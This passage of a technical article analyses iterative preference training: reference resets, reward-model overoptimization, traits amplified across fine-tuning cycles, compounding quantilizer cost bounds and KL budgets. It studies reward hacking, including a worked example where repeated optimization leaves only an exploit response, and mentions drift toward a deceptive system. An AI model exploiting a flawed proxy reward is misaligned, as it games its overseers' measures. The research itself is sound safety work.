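Some developers reset the reference to fix a training run that has gone wrong. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long reasoning run whose score on programming problems suddenly dropped, and other runs that stopped improving as the KL divergence spiked. The team replaced the reference and cleared the optimizer's state at the same time, so either change may have caused any recovery.

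### Flatter optima and a more accurate reward model

Ackermann and colleagues think resets guide training towards flat optima, where small changes to the network's parameters barely reduce the reward. They argue that the proxy is more accurate there. People should value two nearly identical summaries almost equally, so a proxy that scores them far apart must be wrong about at least one.

Their proof makes this precise. Call two responses close if the distance between them is at most δ, and suppose the true rewards of close responses differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy are close but have proxy rewards more than K apart, where K is larger than Lδ. Then

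proxy's Bradley-Terry loss − lowest possible loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the proxy's loss is at least 0.022 nats above the minimum. A policy that avoids such pairs removes this source of error.

The team then tracked a Pythia run. After each reset, the gradient became large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. The optimum also became flatter, measured by the largest loss of reward among 32 random changes to the parameters. The proxy became more accurate on the policy's current summaries. This could explain why long rounds worked better, since the gradient shrank most after the reward had stopped rising.

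The theory has a large gap because it assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy adds Gaussian noise to its choice, neither of which is true of text. It also covers only sharp errors. If a reward model scores every long answer slightly too high, its error is smooth, and a search for flat optima would not avoid it. The team acknowledges that such a search could cause reward hacking if the proxy has a flat but incorrect maximum.

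Average proxy accuracy can't be the whole reason for the gain from resets. When the team compared policies on which the proxy was equally accurate, those trained with resets still had higher gold rewards.

A more direct test penalizes large gradients explicitly, which the team calls gradient regularization. On the summarization task with the smaller Pythia model, the best of these runs had a win rate of 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for GRPO with a fixed reference and 78.1% for GRPO with resets. This comparison is rough because the 58.4% comes from tests of implementation details that were each run only once.

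Gradient regularization did much better on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Here GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the results. The table again gives win rates in percent, for Qwen models.

| Model | No penalty | Fixed reference | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

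Resetting the reference policy worked no better than keeping it fixed on this task. However, the 0.5B and 3B models trained for at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval.

For the 1.5B model, the team repeated the whole process three times, including fine-tuning and reward modelling. Resets scored 2.8 and 0.5 points below the fixed reference in two repeats and 3.9 points above it in the third, which had the most accurate reward model. If resets mainly protected against reward hacking, they should have helped most where the reward model was weakest.

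### Retraining the reward model in every round

The proxy is easier to keep accurate if developers collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and the team trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and the proxy had 70 or 160 million. They repeated most settings eight times.

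The team trained the new proxy on the latest comparisons alone, on a sample from all rounds, or on everything collected so far. Keeping everything worked best, especially at 50 to 200 nats from the fine-tuned checkpoint. Part of the benefit comes from quantity, since keeping everything gives the last proxy four times as much data as the first. But the proxies trained on a constant amount of data also improved over the rounds.

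Combining the proxies themselves was less useful. The team tried averaging their scores, averaging their parameters, and taking the lowest score any proxy gave. With the smaller proxies, none clearly beat the latest proxy alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the results from keeping all the data.

Overoptimization became milder in each round but did not disappear. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The distributions of proxy and gold rewards also continued to separate at high divergence, which average scores can hide.

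The starting policy also mattered. The team tried starting each round from the fine-tuned checkpoint, from the latest policy, or from an average of the policy's parameters at the start and end of the previous round.

Restarting was the most reliable method. Runs that continued from the latest policy overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four. By then the policy's outputs had lost much of their variety, so the improved reward model could do little to help. With parameter averaging, the average result improved steadily, but the worst runs still did poorly.

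A restart discards the damaged policy, but the comparisons of its bad responses stay in the reward model's training data, so the reward model still learns from them. However, the new policy in each round must relearn whatever the previous one did well, and Wolf and colleagues note that this limits how far optimization can go.

### When a trait grows from cycle to cycle

To look for a different problem, Roe and colleagues gave models a recognizable trait and measured whether it grew as each model learned from the previous model's responses. The traits included "lucky" (superstitious optimism), "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), misanthropy, and misalignment (represented by reckless financial advice).

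In the DPO experiments, a first cycle of 100 preference pairs introduced the trait to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each later cycle, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. This imitates users who always prefer the newest version. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait in the model's answers to 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 100.

When each cycle continued from the latest model, bliss grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. The lucky trait grew in most settings and sometimes reached an extreme level. It also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two versions back instead of the initial one. GPT-4o-mini usually still rated the answers as coherent, but in one bliss run the sentences became very short by the fourth cycle.

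When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. They kept growing only with a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs in each cycle, and even then the growth ended after the second cycle.

The paper's title calls iterative fine-tuning "mostly idempotent", meaning that repeating it changes little. This describes the experiments in which models only imitated earlier outputs. Traits rarely grew stronger in those experiments, and a model that continued training on its own documents without restarting showed no significant growth either, so continuing from the latest model is not enough to strengthen a trait reliably. In DPO, each cycle also pushes the model away from the rejected responses, which show less of the trait.

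### Separating the starting point from the reference

Roe and colleagues always used the model that started each cycle as the reference for that cycle, so restarting changed both the starting model and the reference. A calculation can estimate which change mattered more.

Write M₀ for the initial model and M_j for the model after cycle j. A response is more likely to be the chosen one if the latest model gives it a higher probability than the initial model does. With enough data, DPO therefore fits the reward log(M_{j−1}(y)/M₀(y)). Let d_j(y) = log M_j(y) − log M₀(y) be the tilt away from the initial model. Apart from a constant, the exact solutions are

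d_j(y) = (1 + 1/β) · d_{j−1}(y) if the reference is the latest model

d_j(y) = (1/β) · d_{j−1}(y) if the reference is the initial model

The experiments included β = 0.1, where these factors are 11 and 10, similar to those in self-rewarding training. Exact training would therefore have strengthened the trait either way.

Actual cycles were much too short for that. Most had 40 to 160 pairs, processed two at a time, so they took at most 80 steps. The table shows the factor by which the tilt changes in one cycle at β = 0.1 if each cycle covers 5% of the distance from its starting point to the exact solution.

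| Training starts from | Reference: latest model | Reference: initial model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Initial model | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Roe and colleagues ran the combinations with factors of 1.50 and 0.50. The factors for the other two combinations suggest that the starting point caused nearly all of the difference, and that a fixed reference would have done little to stop the trait if training had continued from the latest model. The calculation also fits the exception Roe and colleagues found, since longer cycles cover more of the distance and can make the tilt grow even after a restart, but it does not explain why that growth stopped. The reference would matter more at β above 1, where exact cycles shrink the tilt with a fixed reference and increase it with a refreshed one.

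The starting point probably also explains the result in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. They penalized divergence from each round's starting policy, so the reference changed whenever the starting point did. But β was only 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from the reference incurred a penalty of just 0.02, and changing the reference could hardly have affected training.

Neither experiment is therefore good evidence for or against refreshing the reference. Both support restarting from an earlier model, which a developer can do with any reference. Ackermann and colleagues' summarization runs are better evidence about the reference because the policy kept training without a restart in both versions.

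### Noise carried forward by the reference

A refreshed reference preserves the errors of the round that produced it. To reduce this effect, *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) combines the parameters of the current and all earlier policies after each round and uses the resulting model as the next reference. It learns each policy's weight from the preference data, with a term that stops one policy from taking all the weight.

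They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. In rounds two and three, a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled the policy's new responses. In every round, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. The table gives each policy's win rate against the fine-tuned model, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano.

| Labels swapped | Latest policy as reference: rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Merged reference: rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
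|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 / 62.0 / 63.9 | 58.2 / 66.1 / 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 / 61.5 / 59.7 | 56.8 / 62.9 / 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 / 55.4 / 53.2 | 53.0 / 57.4 / 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 / 50.1 / 49.0 | 50.6 / 51.3 / 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 / 46.7 / 42.8 | 49.2 / 48.5 / 46.4 |

Ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round with clean labels, but with 10% of labels swapped, it improved in round two and then declined. This decline was larger on prompts from a different dataset, from 57.4% to 51.1%. The merged reference avoided the decline with either 10% or 30% of labels swapped.

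At 50% noise, the labels carry no information, so the policy can't learn anything from them. At 70%, most labels are wrong, so a policy that follows them gets worse each round. The fall from 49.2% to 42.8% is what repeated training on a bad reward should produce, and averaging past policies only slowed it.

Fu and Xue attribute the benefit to less accumulated noise, but the merged reference also gained 6.9 points in round three with clean labels, compared with 8.7 points at 10% noise and 5.7 at 30%. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from something else. Correcting the loss for the known rate of swapped labels, without merging models, reached 65.9% at 10% noise.

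The experiments also do not test iterative DPO with the original checkpoint as a fixed reference. They show that the latest policy can be a worse reference than a mixture of past policies, but not whether either is better than a fixed one. In the comparison of multi-turn mathematics agents described earlier, updating the reference gave higher accuracy than keeping it fixed.

Random label swaps are also the easiest kind of noise to tolerate, because their effects partly cancel over the rounds, unlike the effects of a labeller's consistent preference for confident answers.

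### Which harms the experiments could detect

The gold-reward experiments can reveal when a policy exploits differences between the proxy and the gold model, but not when it exploits a flaw that both models share. The proxy is trained on the gold model's labels, so if the gold model scores confident mistakes too highly, the proxy will tend to do the same, and training will appear to succeed. Fu and Xue partly avoided this problem by using one model to label the pairs and another to judge win rates.

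Roe and colleagues could detect a trait's growth because they had planted the trait and written questions to bring it out. The same method would miss a trait that nobody thought to ask about. Their coherence scores show how easily this can happen, since the judge kept rating answers highly while the sentences became drastically shorter.

None of the four studies tested resistance to jailbreaks, and their main results are averages, in which rare failures are hard to detect. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses, an evaluation with 2,000 prompts, the number Wolf and colleagues used, would have an 82% chance of containing no such answer. If refreshing the reference made the failure ten times as common, and each dangerous answer scored 5 points below a normal one, the average score would fall by less than 0.005, which a small improvement in ordinary answers would offset.

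## How quantilizer cost bounds compound over rounds

A quantilizer can limit rare harms that average scores miss, even if no one measures those harms. It makes no response more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was under a trusted base distribution, so a harm that is rare enough in the base stays fairly rare. However, if each round's output becomes the next round's base, these factors multiply, and the limit relative to the original base loosens.

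### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization in a 2016 paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market, with an objective that doesn't account for crashes. A maximizer would choose the most profitable plan, even if it caused a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans, such as those that human traders might make, ranks them by expected profit, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

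For a language model, take the original checkpoint π₀ as the base and let u be the utility function that ranks the responses. The quantilizer's policy is

Q(y) = π₀(y)/q if y is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

A response that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the same as the base, and as q approaches 0 it returns only the highest-utility response the base can produce.

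Every response therefore satisfies Q(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q. Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q) · c(y) = E_π₀[c]/q

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

Conversely, if a policy P keeps every possible cost within 1/q times the base's, then P(y) can't exceed π₀(y)/q for any response y, because one possible cost is 1 for y and 0 for all other responses. No policy with this guarantee has higher expected utility than a quantilizer, which gives the best responses as much probability as that cap allows, working down from the top.

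### Costs that nobody measures

The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so the same inequality covers computer infections, market crashes and harms nobody has thought of. In the earlier antivirus example, the harmful suggestion had the highest reward and appeared in 1% of the checkpoint's answers, for an average cost of 1 unit. A 0.1-quantilizer would make that suggestion 10% of the time, for an average cost of 10 units. That is a bad result, but the developer could have known the limit in advance without counting any infections.

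The developer must have reason to believe that the base policy's average cost is low. Testing gives only limited assurance of this. If none of 3,000 sampled responses is harmful, the true rate of harmful responses could still be about 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise that rate to 1%.

The cost must also be non-negative, so benefits can't be counted as offsetting harms. Suppose half the base's responses have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 100. The base's average effect is zero, so it appears safe. If a 0.5-quantilizer's utility favours the harmful half, its average effect is −100. The theorem still holds for the harm alone, which only doubles from an average of 50 to 100, but the quantilizer has lost the benefits that offset that harm in the base.

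Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what remains when unmeasured benefits are possible but limited. If the unmeasured effect averages at least −k under the base and never exceeds b, its average under the quantilizer is at least

−k/q − b · (1 − q)/q

With k = 0 and b = 1, this is −9 at q = 0.1 and −99 at q = 0.01. If the benefits have no upper limit, only the base policy has a guarantee.

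Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using networks trained to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize the flawed score. They did much better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations on a hopping robot at q = 0.01, but somewhat worse on a driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task where the theory's guarantee applied. A trained network also only approximates Q, so if it gives a response twice the probability it should, the factor for that response can be 2/q instead of 1/q.

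### Each output becomes the next base

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling n responses from a generative model and returning the best. The chance of returning a particular response is at most n times its original probability, so best-of-n has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The post points out that this is inefficient, since a factor of a million requires a million samples for every answer.

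Retraining achieves the same optimization with far fewer samples. A developer can draw 10 samples per prompt, train the model to imitate the highest-ranked one, and repeat the process with the new model. If the ranking stays the same and the imitation is perfect, six rounds are equivalent to taking the best of a million samples from the original model. If the original model gave the top-ranked response with a probability of one in a million, the final model would give it 63% of the time.

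The cost bound follows this process round by round. Let π_t be the policy after round t and q_t the fraction used in that round. Each round caps the new probability at 1/q_t times the old one, so

π_k(y) ≤ π_{k−1}(y)/q_k ≤ … ≤ π₀(y)/(q₁ · q₂ · … · q_k)

and, by the same sum as before,

E_{π_k}[c] ≤ E_π₀[c]/(q₁ · q₂ · … · q_k)

Suppose the checkpoint gives a harmful response once in a million times and q is 0.1 in every round. The bound on that response's probability is 0.00001 after one round, 0.001 after three and 0.1 after five. After six rounds it is 1, which rules out nothing. Training errors make the bound grow faster. If the network can double a response's intended probability in every round, the bound grows by a factor of 20 per round and is useless after five.

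Mixing old data with new slows this growth, but it remains exponential. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes an agent that trains partly on its own output and aims for a high percentile of the rewards seen so far, such as the 95th, so its target rises as rewards improve. As a simplified version, suppose 10% of each new base comes from the top 5% of the old one and the rest is unchanged. A response can then become at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 times as common per round. Over six rounds, this allows a factor of about 600, compared with 64 million if the top 5% replaced the base completely.

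### When the product is exact

If every round uses the same utility function, multiplying the worst cases of each round gives a tight bound, although such bounds are often far too pessimistic. After one round, the policy is π₀ restricted to its top fraction q. The second round keeps the top fraction q of that policy, which is the top q² of π₀ because the ranking hasn't changed. By induction, k rounds give the same policy as a single quantilizer with fraction q^k. Any response in the top q^k is then exactly 1/q^k times as likely as under π₀.

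The table shows the results of repeated quantilization with q = 0.1 on the earlier three-response example, whose responses score 0, 1 and 2. The response that scores 2 is the exploit. Its true value is 0, so its unmeasured cost is 2.

| Rounds | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average score | Bound on cost | Score minus bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
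| 1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 2 | 0 |

The first round works very well, since it removes the ordinary responses and the exploit is still rare, but after the third round only the exploit remains. The cost equals its bound in every round because all of it comes from the top-ranked response.

The last column is a lower limit on true quality, and it peaks after round one. To calculate it, a developer needs the average score and the checkpoint's average cost of 0.002, but doesn't need to know which response is the exploit. People could estimate the average cost by carefully grading a large sample of the checkpoint's responses. The bound from the original base can therefore help a developer decide when to stop training, unlike the proxy reward alone. This rule is cautious, though, and would stop training too early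 if the high scores were accurate.

### When the product is loose

How much the cost really grows depends on where it sits in the ranking. Let s be the share of the current policy's expected cost that comes from the responses the quantilizer keeps. Then

E_{π_{t+1}}[c] = (s/q) · E_{π_t}[c]

If all the cost is in the top fraction, s = 1 and the cost grows by the full factor of 1/q each round. If harm is unrelated to utility, the top fraction contains its proportional share of the cost, so s = q and the cost stays the same for any number of rounds. If utility tends to favour harmless responses, the cost falls. In an intermediate case, with s = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the cost doubles every round. After six rounds, a one-in-a-million harm would have a probability of 64 in a million, although the bound allows it to be certain.

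Changing the utility function between rounds can also stop these increases from compounding. A long harmful answer may become ten times as likely in a round that rewards detail and then be eliminated in a round that rewards brevity. A response reaches the product bound only if it stays in the top fraction every round. If its rank were random in each round, it would have a 10% chance of becoming ten times as likely and a 90% chance of being eliminated, so its expected probability would not change.

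Real reward functions are rarely that independent. Successive reward models often learn from overlapping comparisons, and all of them may give high scores to a confident tone or flattery. When nobody can measure the cost, s is unknown. A developer who can't show that harm is unrelated to the ranking can rely only on the product.

### The same argument for KL-penalized training

Preference training usually applies an exponential tilt instead of a cut-off. If the reward stays within a known range, the tilt has a cap too. One exact round changes the probability of y by the factor

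π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z

Let r_min and r_max be the lowest and highest possible rewards, and let R = r_max − r_min. Z is the average of exp(r/β) under π_t, so it is at least exp(r_min/β). The numerator is at most exp(r_max/β). Therefore

π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y) ≤ exp(R/β)

and after k rounds

E_{π_k}[c] ≤ exp(kR/β) · E_π₀[c]

In the worst case, a KL-penalized round with reward range R and penalty β is like a quantilizer with q = exp(−R/β). A factor of 10 (q = 0.1) corresponds to β = R/2.3. If the reward range or the penalty changes between rounds, the bound over all rounds is the product of the per-round factors exp(R_t/β_t).

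With the scores above, R = 2. At β = 1, the exploit's share compares with its bound as follows.

| Refreshed rounds | Exploit | Bound from the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 12% | 40% |
| 4 | 32% | none (above 100%) |

The bound is close at first because most responses score 0, which keeps Z near its minimum. As high-scoring responses become more common, Z grows and each further gain is smaller.

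At penalty strengths common in practice, the bound is much weaker. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the probability of a harm can grow by a factor of up to 22,000 in one round, so a one-in-a-million harm could reach a probability of about 2%. After two rounds the factor is 485 million, which puts the bound for that harm above 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

In a KL-penalized round, the cap also depends on the size of the scores, whereas a quantilizer uses only their order. If a bug gives one response a score of 100 when the others are between 0 and 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 still makes that response at most 10 times as likely, but a KL-penalized round may make it almost certain. Clipping the rewards to a fixed range restores the cap, but DPO's implicit reward has no such range. A low average KL divergence does not guarantee the cap, because the cap limits the largest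 change to any response's probability.

Developers can limit the total factor by setting the strength of each round's optimization according to the number of rounds. For a total factor of 10 over six quantilizer rounds, each round must keep the top 68%, since 0.68⁶ ≈ 0.1. With k KL-penalized rounds, multiplying β by k keeps the total at exp(R/β), where β is the original value. With a fixed regularization target, developers don't need to know the number of rounds in advance, because exact updates that start at the target never exceed a total factor of exp(R/τ), even if the reward changes within its range.

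### A guarantee that stays true while its base moves

After each refreshed round, the new policy's expected cost is at most 1/q times the previous policy's. In the three-response table, the costs are 0.002, 0.02, 0.2 and 2. The final policy gives only the exploit, yet it meets the same per-round bound as the nearly ideal first-round policy. A developer who checks only that bound would find no problem with any of these policies.

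The original guarantee was useful because people knew something about the base. MIRI describes a system that tries to lower cancer rates by increasing some other terminal illness. People would hardly ever propose such a plan, so a quantilizer based on human plans is unlikely to choose it. But if the utility function ranks the plan highly, the first round of 0.1-quantilization makes it 10 times as common, and the second round starts from that higher frequency. Once the plan makes up a tenth of the base, a 0.1-quantilizer may choose nothing else. Unless someone tests the new base, all that is known about its cost is the bound inherited from the old one.

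A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested a gradual version of this: asking a model for the work of a fairly good biologist, feeding the results back into training, and letting the model's idea of "fairly good" rise over time. The commenter didn't know whether this would be safer than asking for superhuman research directly. The post's author thought a gradual path might avoid a sudden switch to a deceptive system, but saw no reason why a smooth path couldn't also lead from an average human to a dangerous model. The product bound supports the second point, since it limits each step but doesn't restrict where the steps eventually lead.

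### Many decisions from one fixed base

Using a quantilizer many times is different from replacing its base many times. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer answers a long series of prompts, always with the original checkpoint as its base. The expected cost of each answer is at most 10 times the base's. If the total cost is the sum of the costs of the answers, its expected value is also at most 10 times the base's, however many answers there are.

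The factor can grow if the harm comes from a combination of messages. Suppose an assistant sends six messages, each containing one of ten equally common pieces of code, and one particular sequence of six pieces forms a destructive program. The base policy would produce that sequence once in a million times. If the utility function favours each of those pieces in turn, a 0.1-quantilizer applied to each message sends all six every time. This is one way quantilizers can fail in repeated games, a weakness MIRI mentions. Applying the quantilizer to the whole conversation at once would keep the factor at 10.

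Quantilal control extends quantilization to sequences in which each action affects later situations. It assumes that the unknown cost adds up over the states the system visits. Let σ be the fixed base policy, and let Z_π(s) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state s, with later time counting for less. Quantilal control chooses the policy that maximizes

E_{Z_π}[r] − η · max_s Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

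The second term is the worst case over all non-negative costs that average at most 1 under σ, and η sets its weight. The proof is the quantilizer proof with states in place of responses. If no state becomes more than M times as common as under σ, the average of any such cost is at most M times its average under σ. In a finite task with standard discounting, a computer can efficiently find a best policy that uses the same rule at every step, though that rule may need to choose actions randomly.

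A hospital delivery robot might spend 0.01% of its time blocking the emergency entrance under the base policy. If quantilal control gives a ratio of 10, the new policy blocks the entrance at most 0.1% of the time, with time weighted in the same way, however long the robot works. But if engineers make each week's policy the next week's base, and the ratio is 10 each week, the limit rises tenfold every week. It is 0.1% in the first week, 1% in the second, 10% in the third and 100% in the fourth, when the robot could block the entrance all the time.

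## Measuring total divergence from the original checkpoint

A cumulative budget limits how far the current policy can be from the original checkpoint, whichever reference each round uses. With a budget of B nats, KL(π_t ‖ π₀) ≤ B must hold after every round t. Limiting each round's divergence from its own reference, or the sum of those divergences, does not ensure this.

### Why per-round divergences do not add up

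KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

Suppose a policy outputs a number instead of text, drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and each round of training raises the mean by 0.2. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference between their means, so each round's policy is 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats from the previous one. Over fifty rounds, these divergences sum to 1 nat. But the mean has moved by 10, so the final policy is 10²/2 = 50 nats from the original. Making the same move in 5,000 smaller rounds would reduce the sum to 0.01 nats and leave the true divergence at 50.

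In the earlier example with an ordinary, a good and an exploitative response, the divergences from the ten rounds sum to only 0.94 nats, while the true divergence from the original checkpoint is 6.9 nats.

The log-ratios themselves do add up:

KL(π_k ‖ π₀) = E_{π_k}[log(π₁/π₀)] + E_{π_k}[log(π₂/π₁)] + … + E_{π_k}[log(π_k/π_{k−1})]

Every average here is over the final policy's responses, whereas each round's KL is an average over that round's own responses. In the Gaussian example, the first round's log-ratio averages 0.02 nats over numbers drawn from the first round's policy but 1.98 nats over numbers drawn from the final policy, because the first round made most of the latter much more likely.

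Per-round divergences can greatly understate the total divergence after only two rounds. For example, a long text might have a probability of e^(−1000) under the original checkpoint. If the first round raises it to 0.1% and the second to 20%, each round can move the policy less than 1 nat from the previous one, but the final policy is about 200 nats from the checkpoint.

The maximum log density ratio does not have this weakness. It is the largest value of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over all responses:

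D_max(π_k ‖ π₀) ≤ D_max(π₁ ‖ π₀) + … + D_max(π_k ‖ π_{k−1})

This is the quantilizer product bound in logarithms. In the two-round example, the first round has a D_max of 993 nats, so a developer who tracked it would notice the jump. In the Gaussian example, D_max is infinite in every round because the log-ratio grows without limit as the numbers get larger. The sum is then a valid bound but gives no information.

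### How much a KL budget limits a rare event

Suppose an event, such as a dangerous answer, has probability p under π₀ and P under π. Sorting all responses into two groups, those in which the event occurs and those in which it does not, can't increase the KL divergence. So if π is within the budget,

B ≥ P log(P/p) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − p)) ≥ P log(1/p) − log 2

The second step uses two facts: P log P + (1 − P) log(1 − P) is never below −log 2, and (1 − P) log(1/(1 − p)) is never negative. Rearranging gives

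P ≤ (B + log 2)/log(1/p)

The table applies this to an event with probability one in a million under the checkpoint. The last column shows the highest probability that a limit of B on the maximum log density ratio would allow the event to have.

| B | KL budget, by the formula | KL budget, exact maximum | Density-ratio limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 5.7% | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 nat | 12% | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
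| 5 nats | 41% | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 nats | 77% | 76% | 2.2% |

At 5 nats, the event can be almost 2,800 times as likely under the KL budget as under the density-ratio limit. A policy reaches the highest probability the KL budget allows by producing the event 41% of the time and otherwise answering exactly as the checkpoint would. KL is an average, so one event can use up the whole budget. Keeping this event below 0.1% would require a KL budget of about 0.006 nats, which is too small for almost any useful training.

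### Ways to enforce a budget

A second penalty towards π₀, as in the two-KL update, discourages divergence but doesn't set an explicit limit. If rewards span a range R and training solves the problem exactly, the final divergence is at most R/τ, because any policy further away would score worse than π₀. Real training is harder to control. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) had trouble tuning a constant penalty per token. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, but when they made the penalty strong enough to prevent this, the policy didn't learn at all. They instead designed a network that takes a KL budget as an input and can't exceed it, and raised the budget gradually during training.

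Developers can also stop a run when its divergence reaches a threshold. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) stopped any run whose KL from the fine-tuned model reached 200. A run with no penalty got there after about 1,000 of its planned 9,000 steps. A threshold this high does more to save computation than to limit risk, because 200 nats is enough to make an event certain even if its original probability was as low as about 10⁻⁸⁷.

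Restarting each round from π₀ resets the policy's divergence from π₀ to zero, but it keeps total divergence within a budget only if the round also measures divergence from π₀. If the restarted policy trains against a refreshed reference, the objective still favors moving back toward the previous policy.

Some tasks limit total divergence on their own. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, exact refreshed rounds converge to the original checkpoint restricted to its correct answers. If the checkpoint is right with probability p, that limit is log(1/p) nats away, or 1.2 nats for p = 30%, however many rounds follow. This makes it less risky to drop the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two recent model families, did so. A flawed checking rule removes this protection because it counts some wrong answers as correct.

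### Averaging the weights back

WARP refreshes the reference but also pulls the model back towards its starting point. In each iteration, Ramé and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, with the prompts in different orders. A KL penalty discouraged each copy from diverging from a moving average of its own weights, which moved 1% of the way to the copy's current weights after every step. They then merged the two copies and moved the starting weights 30% of the way to the merged model to get the starting point for the next iteration.

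Moving a trained model part of the way back toward the original checkpoint reduces KL proportionally more than it reduces the reward gain. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance from the checkpoint, so a model that keeps 30% of the change has about 9% of the KL. If reward rises at a constant rate along the same path, the model keeps about 30% of the reward gain.

The moving reference did better than a fixed one in these experiments. When both used a penalty strength of 0.1, the reward soon stopped rising with the fixed reference. At 0.01, the fixed reference's reward matched the moving one's while KL was low, but then levelled off. These rewards came from the proxy used for training. The team had no stronger model to serve as a gold reward, and acknowledged that the proxy was accurate only at low KL.

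Side-by-side comparisons with other companies' models are better evidence of quality. A positive score in the table means the Gemma policy won on balance, with each "better" verdict counting as 1 and each "slightly better" as 0.5.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (earlier release) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Moving reference only | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
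| WARP, iteration 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, iteration 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Refreshing the reference therefore only matched the earlier release. The improvement came from merging and averaging back, and it ended after the third iteration. The third-iteration model also scored higher than the earlier release on standard benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics (66.8% against 55.6%).

WARP's averaging does not limit total divergence from the original checkpoint, because each iteration pulls the model back towards that iteration's starting point, which moves between iterations. If training moves the weights by the same amount v in the same direction each time, each iteration adds 0.3v, and the model is 1.5v from the original checkpoint after five iterations. The full method ends by interpolating towards the fine-tuned model, which lets developers choose a lower KL.

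An earlier method, Elastic Reset, periodically replaces the policy with a moving average of its weights, then resets that average to the original checkpoint. Let w be the original checkpoint's share of the average when a reset occurs, and let v be the furthest the weights can move between resets. Just after a reset, the policy's weights are at most v(1 − w)/w from the original checkpoint. If the average moves 1% of the way toward the policy at each step and resets occur every 100 steps, w is 37% and the limit is 1.7v, no matter how long training lasts. This limits the distance between weights, not the KL divergence, so developers would still have to measure KL. In tests on translation, film-review sentiment and technical question answering, Elastic Reset achieved higher rewards with less drift.

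Later work applies the same idea to the models' outputs. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) mixes the next-token scores of a reference model and an aligned one, using an adjustable weight to set the degree of alignment. Training on such a mixture cut a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's token use by 55% without lowering its performance.

### Estimating KL from samples

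Nobody can calculate the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because it is a sum over every possible text. The usual estimate samples responses from π and averages log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that this estimate is correct on average but noisy, and can be negative although the true divergence never is.

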